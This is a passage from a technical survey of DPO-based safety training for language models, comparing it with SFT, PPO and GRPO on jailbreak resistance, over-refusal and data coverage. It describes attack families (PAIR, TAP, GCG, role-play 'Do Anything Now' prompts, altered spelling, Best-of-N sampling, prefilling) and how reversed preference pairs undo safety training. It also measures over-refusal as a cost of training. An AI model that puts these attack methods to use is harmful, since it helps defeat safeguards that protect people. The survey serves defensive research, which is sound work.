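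Scoring the parts of a response separately makes the data harder to produce, since each response needs a boundary between its parts and a judgment of each one. For a chat model that answers directly, preference pairs that start partway through a harmful answer are probably easier to try. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would start from the same SFT model and train one version with standard DPO, one with DPO on such pairs, and one with a loss that weights the parts. They would then test all three with harmful text at the start and in the middle of the response.

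### Using what the model still recognizes

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted responses with the markers that normally introduce the assistant's turn, then trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden vectors at those markers. It found a strong signal of harmfulness there, and harmful and harmless responses became easier to separate as the response got longer.

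The harmfulness signal was much weaker at tokens the model had written itself. Other tokens from the same header also revealed the signal, and even the word "assistant" worked far better than a neutral token such as a line break. This agrees with the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. It also qualifies the idea that the effect of safety training stops after a few tokens, since deeper into a response the model becomes better at recognizing harm but less likely to act on that recognition.

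A developer could use this signal to check a response at intervals and stop it when the classifier detects harm, without retraining the model. The check would cover prefilled text as well as text the model wrote. But it protects only services whose operator controls generation. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the check out, so for open models the ability to stop a harmful response partway through has to be in the weights.

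## Testing against jailbreaks and comparing with other training methods

Prefilling works only for someone who can write the start of the model's response. Most people trying to get around a refusal can change only the prompt, so jailbreak prompts are the more common test of safety training. They are also the usual basis for claims that DPO makes models safer or less safe than SFT or RLHF. Such claims mean little unless each method had the same chance to succeed.

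### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of training methods should start each method from the same model. DPO normally follows SFT, so a common design compares an SFT model with the same model after a round of DPO. This shows what the DPO round changed, but not whether another round of SFT would have done as well. A fair test also includes a copy of the SFT model given more SFT, on the same prompts as the DPO round and for a similar amount of training.

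Matching the data is harder because SFT learns only from the refusal, while DPO also learns from the harmful answer. A dataset can also suit one method and not the other. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which models trained with SFT on the chosen responses from 30,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts. The chosen response in that dataset is the less harmful of the two and often answers part of the request, so it is a bad one to imitate, although DPO can still learn from the pair. A comparison should therefore use refusals good enough for SFT.

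The amount of effort put into an attack can change how large a difference looks. Suppose training cuts the chance that any one try succeeds from 2% to 0.5%. With 200 independent tries at each request, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 98% to 63%. With 2,000 tries, it is close to 100% both before and after training. If the attack searches for weaknesses in a particular model, the tester has to repeat the search on every trained version. Prompts found on the original model may fail on a new version just because they were tailored to the original.

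Since nearly any method can lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more, the versions being compared should also have similar over-refusal rates. One way to do this is to train models with each method at several strengths and compare those whose over-refusal rates are closest. The same judge must score every version, and a person must check its scores for each one.

Finally, the test needs enough prompts and more than one training run. With 200 harmful prompts and an ASR near 30%, a gap of less than about 9 points between two versions could easily be due to chance. Training also adds randomness: when Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO four times, changing only the random seed, ASR ranged from 20% to 37%.

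### Hardening released models with DPO

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* tested whether DPO helps at all against attacks that were not in its training data. It used Egida, a dataset of 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public sources, and combined the requests with 20 attack styles to make 61,830 prompts. The researchers kept three topic groups and nine attack styles for testing only, including some of the styles that worked best on the original models.

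The training used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion. All four were finished chat models that their developers had already trained with DPO. The rejected responses were each model's own harmful answers to the training prompts, and the chosen responses were safe answers from Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

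DPO reduced the attack success rate by 10% to 30%, presumably in percentage points, on topics and attack styles that the models had not seen in training. The strongest remaining attack style succeeded around 5% of the time, according to the paper. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. At 2025 cloud prices, the largest of these training runs would have cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

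These pairs resemble the worst-performing ones in *More is Less*, whose chosen responses came from another model and whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. But every rejected response in Egida was harmful, whereas the earlier study labeled responses only by which model wrote them. Egida's success therefore supports the view that wrong labels caused much of the damage in *More is Less*, although the two studies used different models and tests.

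Model family mattered more than size. Llama-3.1-8B became safer than Qwen-2.5-72B after only 1,000 pairs, even though larger models had been safer before training. The researchers found nothing in the developers' reports to explain this. A comparison of training methods on one family may therefore not hold for another.

The test has two main limits. The attack styles were fixed templates, so the attacks weren't adapted to the trained models. The labels from the judge, Llama Guard 3, also differed from human labels on about 22% of responses, excluding those that people marked as uncertain. People disagreed with each other about as often. The judge is accurate enough to detect a large drop in ASR, but not to distinguish a final rate of 5% from, say, 10%.

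#### What more data cost

All of the chosen responses were refusals, so over-refusal was a risk. After training on up to 6,500 pairs, three of the four models refused harmless OR-Bench prompts about as often as before. But Llama-3.1-70B, which became the safest of the four, refused more than 20% of them after about 4,000 pairs.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, adding prompts from other collections. With 50,000 examples, the Llama model refused up to 35% of the general OR-Bench prompts and 70% of the hard ones. The Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000. The paper associates these losses with training on at least 10,000 examples, but in Llama-3.1-70B they started with far fewer.

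Part of the difference between the two Llama models may come from the training settings, since the large models were trained with a learning rate ten times higher. The settings can't explain all of it, because Qwen-2.5-72B had the same settings as Llama-3.1-70B and did not start refusing more.

General ability declined less on tests with fixed answers than on open-ended ones. Llama-3.1-70B kept its score on the fixed-answer tests, but its written answers overlapped far less with the reference answers. Overlap depends on wording, so it falls if a model changes its style or refuses, even when its knowledge is intact. At 100,000 examples, Qwen-2.5-72B lost about 10% of its score on the fixed-answer tests.

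The paper advises against mixing safe requests into the training data. This advice seems to conflict with the over-refusal in the paper's larger runs and with Neuwinger and colleagues' results with contrast pairs. A builder who follows the Egida recipe should probably add contrast pairs and, with or without them, pause to measure over-refusal about every thousand pairs.

### DPO against SFT

The main Egida experiments used only DPO, so they can't show whether SFT on the same refusals would have worked as well. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using models that developers had already released. It tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters against 12 jailbreak methods. In most cases, models trained with SFT alone were 10% to 40% more robust than their counterparts also trained with DPO.

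The interpretation of this result depends on what the developers put in their preference pairs. If the pairs rewarded only helpfulness, the result shows, unsurprisingly, that a later stage of training can weaken refusals. Liu, Zheng and Sun found that DPO on helpfulness labels made Llama-2-7B more harmful on average. If the pairs included refusals, the result would be evidence against DPO as a way to teach safety. The overall figure of 10% to 40% doesn't distinguish between these cases, but sorting the models by the content of their DPO data would.

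More than a third of the models also answered over half of the plain harmful requests, so there were few refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Wang and colleagues measured the harmfulness, variety and fluency of the responses but not over-refusal, so some of the less robust models may have refused fewer harmless requests.

#### Training both methods on the same altered prompts

Li and colleagues trained the models themselves, which gave them much more control. They studied attacks that change the characters in a prompt, for example by misspelling a dangerous word. A person can still read the word, but the model's tokenizer splits it into unfamiliar pieces. Models can often understand such words, yet their safety training may never have included any. A scan of 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets found no deliberately altered prompts.

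The obvious fix is to add altered prompts to the training data. The researchers did this with both SFT and DPO, altering half of the harmful prompts and mixing in ordinary helpful data. For the DPO pairs, the rejected response was a harmful answer the model had given under attack. They tested each model on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 200 altered versions of each, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. The table compares runs of the same nominal size.

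| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after DPO (%) | ASR after SFT (%) | Over-refusal before (%) | Over-refusal after DPO (%) | Over-refusal after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |

The paper says that SFT had the lower ASR on all four models, but its figures show this for only three. DPO did slightly better on Mistral. Li and colleagues also warn that gaps of less than 10 points are within the disagreement between their judges, which leaves Llama as the only model with a clear difference. That difference held across several seeds and learning rates, with Llama's ASR staying between 2.5% and 7.0% with SFT and between 34.0% and 44.5% with DPO.

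But SFT achieved this on Llama by making the model refuse two thirds of the harmless prompts. In a further test that supports this reading, the researchers altered prompts that the model would otherwise refuse and measured how often this shifted its first word towards compliance. SFT cut that rate from 65% to 10% on harmful prompts and from 68% to zero on harmless ones, so refusals became harder to overturn whether or not they were justified. After DPO, the rates were 74% and 65%, much as before.

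Li and colleagues conclude that DPO does better when over-refusal must stay within 5 points of its original level. On Llama, however, a smaller SFT run on 200 examples had a lower ASR than the best DPO run (29.5% against 35.5%), with slightly higher over-refusal (8.4% against 7.2%). The ASR gap is again too small to show that SFT is better, but it doesn't support DPO either.

More strikingly, DPO changed so little even though it trained on the same kinds of alteration that the attack used. Too few pairs could explain this for Qwen3-4B, which supplied only 438 because each pair required a harmful answer that the model had actually given. On Llama, however, tripling the number of pairs left the average ASR at 35.8%. Raising the learning rate didn't help either. The researchers trained only small adapters, so DPO on all of a model's weights might do better.

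Attack effort may also explain why DPO helped Llama-3.1-8B in the Egida tests but not in these. A test that allows 200 tries and counts a single harmful answer as a successful attack can hide a real drop in the chance that any one try works.

For a deployed service, screening prompts with Llama Guard 3 worked better than either kind of training. It cut ASR to 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral, while over-refusal rose by less than a percentage point. The drawback is that the service has to run a second model with 8 billion parameters.

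### DPO against PPO and GRPO

There is a theoretical reason to expect PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, to be safer than DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates it with a model that can give only three responses. Suppose the preference data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO can minimize its loss by reducing the second response's probability to zero, however it divides the remaining probability between the other two. In the paper's example, the trained model gives the first response with probability 0.1 and the third with probability 0.9, although nothing in the preference data favors the third.

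PPO can't reach that outcome because its penalty for moving away from the reference model becomes infinite if the model gives a response that the reference never gives. In the example, PPO puts all the probability on the first response.

Real language models give almost every response some small probability, so the protection is weaker in practice. Suppose the reference model gives the first response a probability of 0.5 and the third 0.001. By the formula for the best model under RLHF, with $\beta=0.1$, the third response becomes nine times as likely as the first if

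$$\frac{0.001}{0.5}\,e^{(r_3-r_1)/0.1}=9$$

which requires the reward model to score it 0.84 higher than the first. PPO therefore avoids the unwanted response only as long as the reward model doesn't mistakenly favor it. The example shows that the two methods can fail differently, not how often either one fails.

#### An experiment with shared data

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and PPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started both from the same LLaMA-7B model, which had undergone SFT on general instructions but not on safety data. They then used the same mix of about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety examples for both methods, and also trained PPO's reward model on that mix.

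The harmful prompts used to test the models came from two datasets not used in training, with 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. The table gives results at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the output more random.

| Test set and temperature | Safety score, DPO | Safety score, PPO | Harmful answers, DPO (%) | Harmful answers, PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.857 | 12.6 | 18.0 |
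| BeaverTails, 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.862 | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| DataAdvisor, 0.1 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| DataAdvisor, 1.0 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

DPO was safer than PPO on BeaverTails at both temperatures. On DataAdvisor, PPO was safer at the lower temperature, but the difference was close to zero at the higher one. Testing on only one of these datasets could therefore have favored either method, depending on which dataset was used.

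The safety score is harder to interpret than the rate of harmful answers. It combines that rate with a broader measure of harm and with false refusals of ordinary instructions. Those instructions rarely resemble harmful requests, so they are an easy test of false refusal. At temperature 1.0, the DPO model refused 2.2% of the instructions in the set paired with BeaverTails, and the PPO model refused 5.2%. At temperature 0.1, the paper lists a false refusal rate of 0.9% for the PPO model, but this doesn't seem to match its safety score of 0.857. The DPO figures suggest that the score is a simple average of its components, and if so, the PPO model's false refusal rate would be about 6%.

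Tuning may have limited how safe PPO made the model. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty to keep the model fairly close to the reference, because false refusals rose steeply when the model moved further away. A looser penalty might have produced a safer model that refused more.

DPO and PPO also produced different kinds of refusal. A judge compared each response with a reference answer on whether it warned of consequences or offered a better course of action. On BeaverTails, DPO's responses were at least as good as the reference 56% of the time, compared with 43% for PPO. The gap was wider on DataAdvisor, at 56% against 22%. But DPO was less concise on the ordinary instructions paired with BeaverTails, where it matched the reference for conciseness 32% of the time, compared with 58% for PPO.

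None of these prompts was a jailbreak, so the experiment measures how well safety training generalizes to new harmful requests, not how well it resists attacks. It also can't show whether DPO is better than SFT, because the SFT model, which gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails prompts, was trained without any safety data.

#### Reasoning models

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, often use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's critic. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with DPO on Qwen3-8B.

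| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 38.4 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 31.9 | 34.9 | 2.0 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 30.1 | 2.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1 | 7.4 | 1.2 |

GRPO outperformed DPO by 4 to 5 points, but neither made the model safe. The researchers used both as baselines for their own method and don't describe how they built the DPO pairs. GRPO's results also varied by model, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B it raised the rate of harmful answers to StrongREJECT questions from 8% to 32%.

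ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on safe responses that the model generates itself, did far better than either. Chen and colleagues used ThinkSafe's training data for their own experiments. ThinkSafe's large advantage shows that preference training and reinforcement learning do not always outperform SFT, and it came without the heavy over-refusal that SFT caused in the altered-prompt experiment.

Chen and colleagues explain why GRPO can stall on safety data. If all of the sampled answers to a prompt are equally unsafe, none is above average and the comparison teaches the model nothing. With $G$ samples and a probability $p$ that each one is safe, the chance of getting both safe and unsafe answers is

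$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If GRPO draws eight samples for a prompt, the chance that at least one is safe is 94% when the model answers safely 30% of the time, but only 8% when it does so 1% of the time. GRPO therefore learns least from the prompts where the model most needs to improve. A DPO pair can supply a refusal that the model would almost never produce on its own. This doesn't always work, since the model that Menezes and colleagues trained learned to rank such refusals higher but still didn't give them.

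### Whether any general ranking survives

The published comparisons leave different things uncontrolled. The table lists them roughly from the most controlled to the least.

| Study | Methods compared | Same starting model | Same data | Jailbreaks tested | Over-refusal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DPO and SFT | Yes | Nominally the same amount | Yes, altered characters only | Yes |
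| Janiak and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Yes | Yes | No | On ordinary instructions |
| Chen and colleagues | DPO and GRPO | Yes | DPO pairs not described | Ready-made prompts | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | SFT, with and without DPO | Released counterparts | No | Yes, 12 methods | No |

The evidence does not support a general ranking of training methods, and it is especially divided on SFT. In the small artificial models that Jain and colleagues trained, attacks were harder to construct against DPO than against SFT, whereas Menezes and colleagues got a real model to refuse only when they switched from DPO to SFT.

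Over-refusal seems to depend more on the training data than on the loss. DPO caused less over-refusal than SFT in the altered-prompt experiment and in Neuwinger and colleagues' work, but both studies included helpful answers in the DPO data. In the larger Egida runs, where refusals were always the preferred response, DPO made Llama-3.1-8B refuse most of the hard harmless prompts.

The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of method. In *More is Less*, changing only the source of the responses moved the average ASR from 14% to 57%, or 43 points. The widest gap between DPO and SFT in the matched runs with altered prompts was 29.5 points, and DPO and PPO differed by less than 7 points in their rates of harmful answers. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

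A developer can reasonably choose DPO because it is simple and takes little compute, but studies have not shown that it is more robust. To find out whether it suits a particular model, the developer could train DPO and SFT versions on the same refusals, with at least three seeds each, and rerun the attacks on every version.

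## Checking which harmful responses the pairs leave out

Rerunning attacks on several trained versions measures only the harmful answers that those attacks elicit. Other harmful answers may be just as easy to elicit, because the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs. Two models can have the same loss but differ enormously in how often they give a harmful answer that no pair contains.

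Suppose a model can respond in three ways to a request for a message mocking a classmate's stammer. R is a refusal, H1 is a harmful answer that the data include as the rejected response, and H2 is a harmful answer that is not in the data. The table gives invented probabilities for the reference model and for two possible results of training.

| Model | R | H1 | H2 | Ratio of R to H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
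| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Trained model A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90 |
| Trained model B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.909 | 90 |

With $\beta=0.1$, both trained models have a margin of 0.43 and a loss of 0.50, but model A answers harmfully 10% of the time and model B 91%. Further training would raise the ratio of R to H1 without limiting H2.

Likelihood displacement is one way training can end up closer to model B, and in small experiments probability moved to responses outside the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* used an artificial task with eight prompts, eight possible responses and only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses unlikely. *Rethinking DPO* ran a similar test with four responses per prompt and one trained pair. It found that probability also moved to responses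 outside the data with a variant of DPO that stops the chosen response from losing probability.

### Missing prompts and missing responses

H2 is a missing response because the data include the prompt but not this way of complying with it. For the request about the stammer, the rejected response might begin "Sure, here's one that will sting". The model could instead write a comic scene in which a character delivers the insult, or apologize before delivering it.

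If the preference pairs never include a certain disguise, language or format, the loss has no term for prompts that use it. Training then changes the model's behavior on those prompts only by altering weights that the model uses for every prompt. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), call the resulting failure mismatched generalization, where safety training doesn't carry over to a domain in which the model is capable. For example, a model may know enough Hausa to answer a harmful request in it, although all its preference pairs are in English.

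Wei and colleagues distinguish this from competing objectives, where an attack makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to be safe. For example, a prompt can instruct the model not to use the words it usually refuses with. Filling gaps in the data may not be enough to resolve such a conflict.

Attacks can be combined, which makes it hard to avoid leaving prompts out of a dataset. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because safety training did not cover the combination. Ten techniques can be combined two at a time in 45 ways, so a dataset that covers each technique can still miss most combinations.

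A builder can find out which kind of gap a model has by sampling many responses to the training prompts. Harmful samples suggest that the data lack such responses, and the builder can add them as rejected responses. If the model refuses all the training prompts but answers the same requests in disguise, the data need new prompts. A disguised request can also lead to an unusual form of answer, and then the data need both new prompts and new rejected responses.

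### What the theory requires

Coverage is how much of what the model might output is represented in the training pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study the case where the responses in the pairs come from the reference model. They prove that good performance on the pairs guarantees a good model under DPO only if some number $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

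for every prompt, every response and every possible model $\pi$. Since a model could put all its probability on a single response, the reference model has to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$.

The condition is this strict because DPO fits the data only on average. Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in a million samples. DPO's implicit reward for that response could be wrong by 10 points and add only 0.0001 to the average squared error. But the error matters a great deal if the trained model gives that response often.

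PPO needs less coverage because it uses the model's own samples to compute the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The coverage condition therefore has to hold only for models that stay fairly close to the reference. This assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the result to explain reports that PPO outperforms DPO when the preference data lack variety.

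A real language model gives every response some probability, so a suitable $C$ always exists, but this $C$ is far too large to be useful. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. No dataset will contain more than a tiny share of such answers.

An attacker makes the problem worse, because even with good coverage the theory limits only average performance on prompts like those in the data. An attacker who keeps the most harmful of 10,000 responses can make a rare response up to 10,000 times as likely as in normal use, so $C$ may have to be 10,000 times larger. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested Best-of-N attacks on mid-sized open models and found that about 10,000 attempts were enough to succeed on most prompts, though judge errors could account for some of the successes. The theory does not cover attacks that use a disguise missing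 from the data.

### Why a limited dataset may still be enough

A neural network computes all its responses from the same weights, so making one harmful answer less likely also affects similar ones. The argument so far doesn't account for this because it treats responses as unrelated.

Suppose training from the reference model in the table raises the score of anything resembling the refusal R by 2.14 and lowers that of anything resembling H1 by the same amount. R again becomes about 90 times as likely as H1. If H2 resembles H1, its probability falls from 0.10 to 0.003, although no pair contains it. If H2 resembles R, perhaps because it opens with an apology, its probability rises to 0.17.

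Song and colleagues observed both outcomes in simulations. In one, they described 100 responses by 16 shared features and trained only on pairs drawn from the first 50. The best response was not among those 50, but DPO still made it more likely. In the other, the 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered responses, regardless of quality.

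Language models share a great deal between responses, so they should behave more like the first simulation. Rafailov and colleagues found early signs of this in a task unrelated to safety. A model they trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts beat the reference summaries of news articles 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a model trained with PPO.

The most direct evidence on safety comes from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, where DPO also lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for attack styles held out of training. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that steer a model's activations. DPO transferred best between safety domains, particularly from one domain to general safety. This is good evidence of transfer between domains, but transfer to new ways of disguising a request may be harder.

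*AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested transfer between attack families more systematically, though it used a different kind of training that learns which attention heads to rescale and by how much. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes to the training data raised this only to 96.6%, so leaving them out made little difference for this defense. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases.

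Transfer can also fail. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, rephrased prompts often got past a model that had learned to resist four standard attacks. Training does generalize across responses, but a builder can't assume that it covers a particular attack.

### Choosing more varied pairs

If the builder already has a large pool of pairs, one remedy is to choose a subset that covers as many different contrasts as possible. *DOG-DPO* selects this subset before training. It runs a frozen copy of the model on both responses in each pair and subtracts the rejected response's average hidden vector from the chosen response's. The difference represents the direction in which the pair should move the model.

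The method then finds the main directions in the largest of five safety datasets, along with directions specific to each of the others. It describes every pair by its strength along these directions and builds the subset one pair at a time, favoring pairs that are strong and unlike those already chosen. It measures variety with a determinant, which is $1-K^2$ for two pairs of strength 1 with similarity $K$. A near-duplicate adds very little variety, since the determinant is 0.99 when $K=0.1$ but only 0.10 when $K=0.95$.

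The table gives the average ASR over four benchmarks. The "strength only" version ranks pairs by their strength along the shared and dataset-specific directions and ignores overlap between them.

| Pairs used for DPO | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 25.4 |
| 10,000 at random | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| 10,000 by strength only | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 by strength and variety | 23.5 | 4.4 |
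| 30,000 at random | 30.8 | 18.9 |
| 30,000 by strength only | 23.1 | 3.9 |
| 30,000 by strength and variety | 22.8 | 3.4 |
| All 259,000 | 25.6 | 2.3 |

Selection clearly beat random choice, but variety alone lowered the average by four to five points with 10,000 pairs and by less than one point with 30,000. A larger subset probably covers most of the useful directions anyway. On Llama-3.1-8B, even random pairs cut ASR on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised requests, from 51% to 7%. The varied subset cut it to 3.5%, which is only seven fewer prompts out of 200.

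This doesn't necessarily contradict the Egida experiments, where more variety brought no significant benefit. Those experiments varied the prompts, while *DOG-DPO* looked for variety in the contrast between responses. Selecting pairs from a pool also can't add a harmful answer that the pool doesn't contain.

### Collecting fresh pairs from the model

Sampling from the model during training can find responses missing from the pairs. The builder trains on one batch of pairs, samples new responses from the updated model, labels them and trains again. If the first round produces model B, the next batch will almost certainly contain H2, because model B gives that response 91% of the time. The builder can then use H2 as a rejected response.

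Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why sampling new pairs from the model after each update can work much faster than adding to a fixed dataset. Once a batch is large enough, each update brings the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target's responses better. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, repeated sampling needs a number of pairs proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while a fixed dataset can need one proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes a simple linear model and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the numbers don't apply directly to a chat model.

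*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* provides some evidence from safety training. The researchers started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on safe responses. After DPO on the original SafeRLHF pairs, 71.8% of the model's responses were safe, and removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised this to 95.8%. With fresh pairs labeled by a reward model, the rate was 86.7% after one round, 99.7% after two and 99.9% after four.

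Cleaning the fixed pairs therefore helped more than one round of fresh sampling, and only repeated rounds did better. The resulting model was much less helpful than one trained with PPO, which was 99.6% safe. The study didn't test jailbreaks, so these rates don't show that fresh pairs protect against an attacker.

Fresh samples can help even without labels. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization, which adds a penalty to DPO for moving away from the reference model, measured on samples from the model being trained. In the three-response example, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.48 for model A and 1.85 for model B, so the penalty would be smaller for model A. On a summarization task, the method cut the divergence of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 44.9 to 27.1 and improved its summaries. The method's value for safety depends on the reference model, because the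 penalty does nothing to remove a harmful answer that the reference already gives often.

Sampling finds common failures much more easily than rare ones. Ten samples from model A have a 61% chance of including H2. If the probability of H2 were one in a million, thousands of samples would probably miss it, even though another prompt might make H2 likely.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

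Another way to find missing prompts is to train a second model to produce them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request in two ways. The defender gives two responses to each version, and a judge model picks the better one. For harmful requests, the better response is a safe reply with related information, and for harmless ones it is a helpful answer.

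The attacker and the defender both learn from these comparisons with the DPO loss. The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, but it always loses if its rewrite changes the meaning of the request. It gets no extra credit for making the defender write gibberish, as it would if its goal were the opposite of the defender's. The two models have separate weights because a model that learned to write attacks would be a poor defender.

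The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared them with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles. Every row of the table except the last gives ASR. The HarmBench prompts contain ready-made jailbreaks, while PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt their prompts to the model under test. Like PAIR, TAP rewrites its prompt, but it explores several lines of attack at once.

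| Test | Qwen, original (%) | Qwen, Self-RedTeam (%) | Qwen, AdvGame (%) | Llama, original (%) | Llama, Self-RedTeam (%) | Llama, AdvGame (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
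| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts not answered | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 27.2 | 30.1 |

The results for PAIR and TAP are impressive because both attacks could adapt to the trained model. GCG, which often produces unreadable text, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. AdvGame's attacker has a penalty that keeps its prompts readable. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules, are readable but still worked on Llama 42% of the time. An attacker model can also leave gaps, since it covers only the kinds of prompt it learns to write.

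Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama failed to answer 30% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from about 1%, although it improved on XSTest.

The adapting attacker also explains less of the improvement than the method's design suggests. When the researchers kept Qwen's attacker from improving, ASR on HarmBench was 5.1%, almost the same as with the full method. The adapting attacker mattered more on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, where it lowered ASR from 16.6% to 8.5%. Sampling responses from a moving average of the models' recent weights made a bigger difference. When the researchers sampled from the current weights instead, ASR on HarmBench rose to 19.9%.

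The baselines don't include ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the game adds to ordinary DPO. The experiment also used much more compute than the Egida runs, up to 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. A builder might reasonably try filtered pairs and a few rounds of fresh sampling before trying the game.

### Holding out whole attack families

Whichever remedy the builder chooses, a random split between training and test prompts will hide the remaining gaps. If a dataset puts 100 requests into each of 20 attack styles and the builder holds out a random tenth, almost every style will appear in both sets. A model that has only learned to recognize the styles will then pass the test.

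A better test groups the attacks by how they work, such as translation, role play, altered spelling, program code and automated rewriting, and leaves one family out of training at a time. Five families require five training runs, plus one on all of them for comparison. The families have to use different methods. PAIR, an automated rewriting attack, often sets up imaginary scenarios, so a model trained on role play has already been trained on part of what PAIR does. The requests in the held-out attacks should also be absent from the training data.

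The builder can then calculate how much of the protection carries over. Suppose a family's ASR is 40% before training, 5% when training includes that family and 19% when training leaves it out. Training without the family lowers ASR by 21 points, compared with 35 points when the family is included, so 60% of the protection carries over. As in other jailbreak tests, the builder should report each family separately and include harmless requests in the same disguises.

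Combinations of two techniques that the model has seen only separately are also worth testing. The builder should keep one attack family out of every run until all the settings are final. If that family's ASR is much higher than in the earlier held-out tests, the builder has probably tuned the training to the attacks used during development.

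## Testing whether reversed preferences undo the safety training

Someone who can train the model can attack its safety training more directly than with a jailbreak, which leaves the weights unchanged. They can run DPO again with the two responses in each pair swapped, so that the harmful answer is the preferred one. Reversed pairs can also enter a dataset by mistake or through sabotage. Developers and evaluators therefore need to know how many reversed pairs the safety training can withstand, and who could add them.

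### Why the loss gives no protection

Swapping the two responses in a preference pair changes only the sign of the margin. The loss goes from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so each training step now pushes the probability of the harmful answer up and that of the refusal down. At a margin of zero, the steps for the original and reversed pairs are equal in size and opposite in direction.

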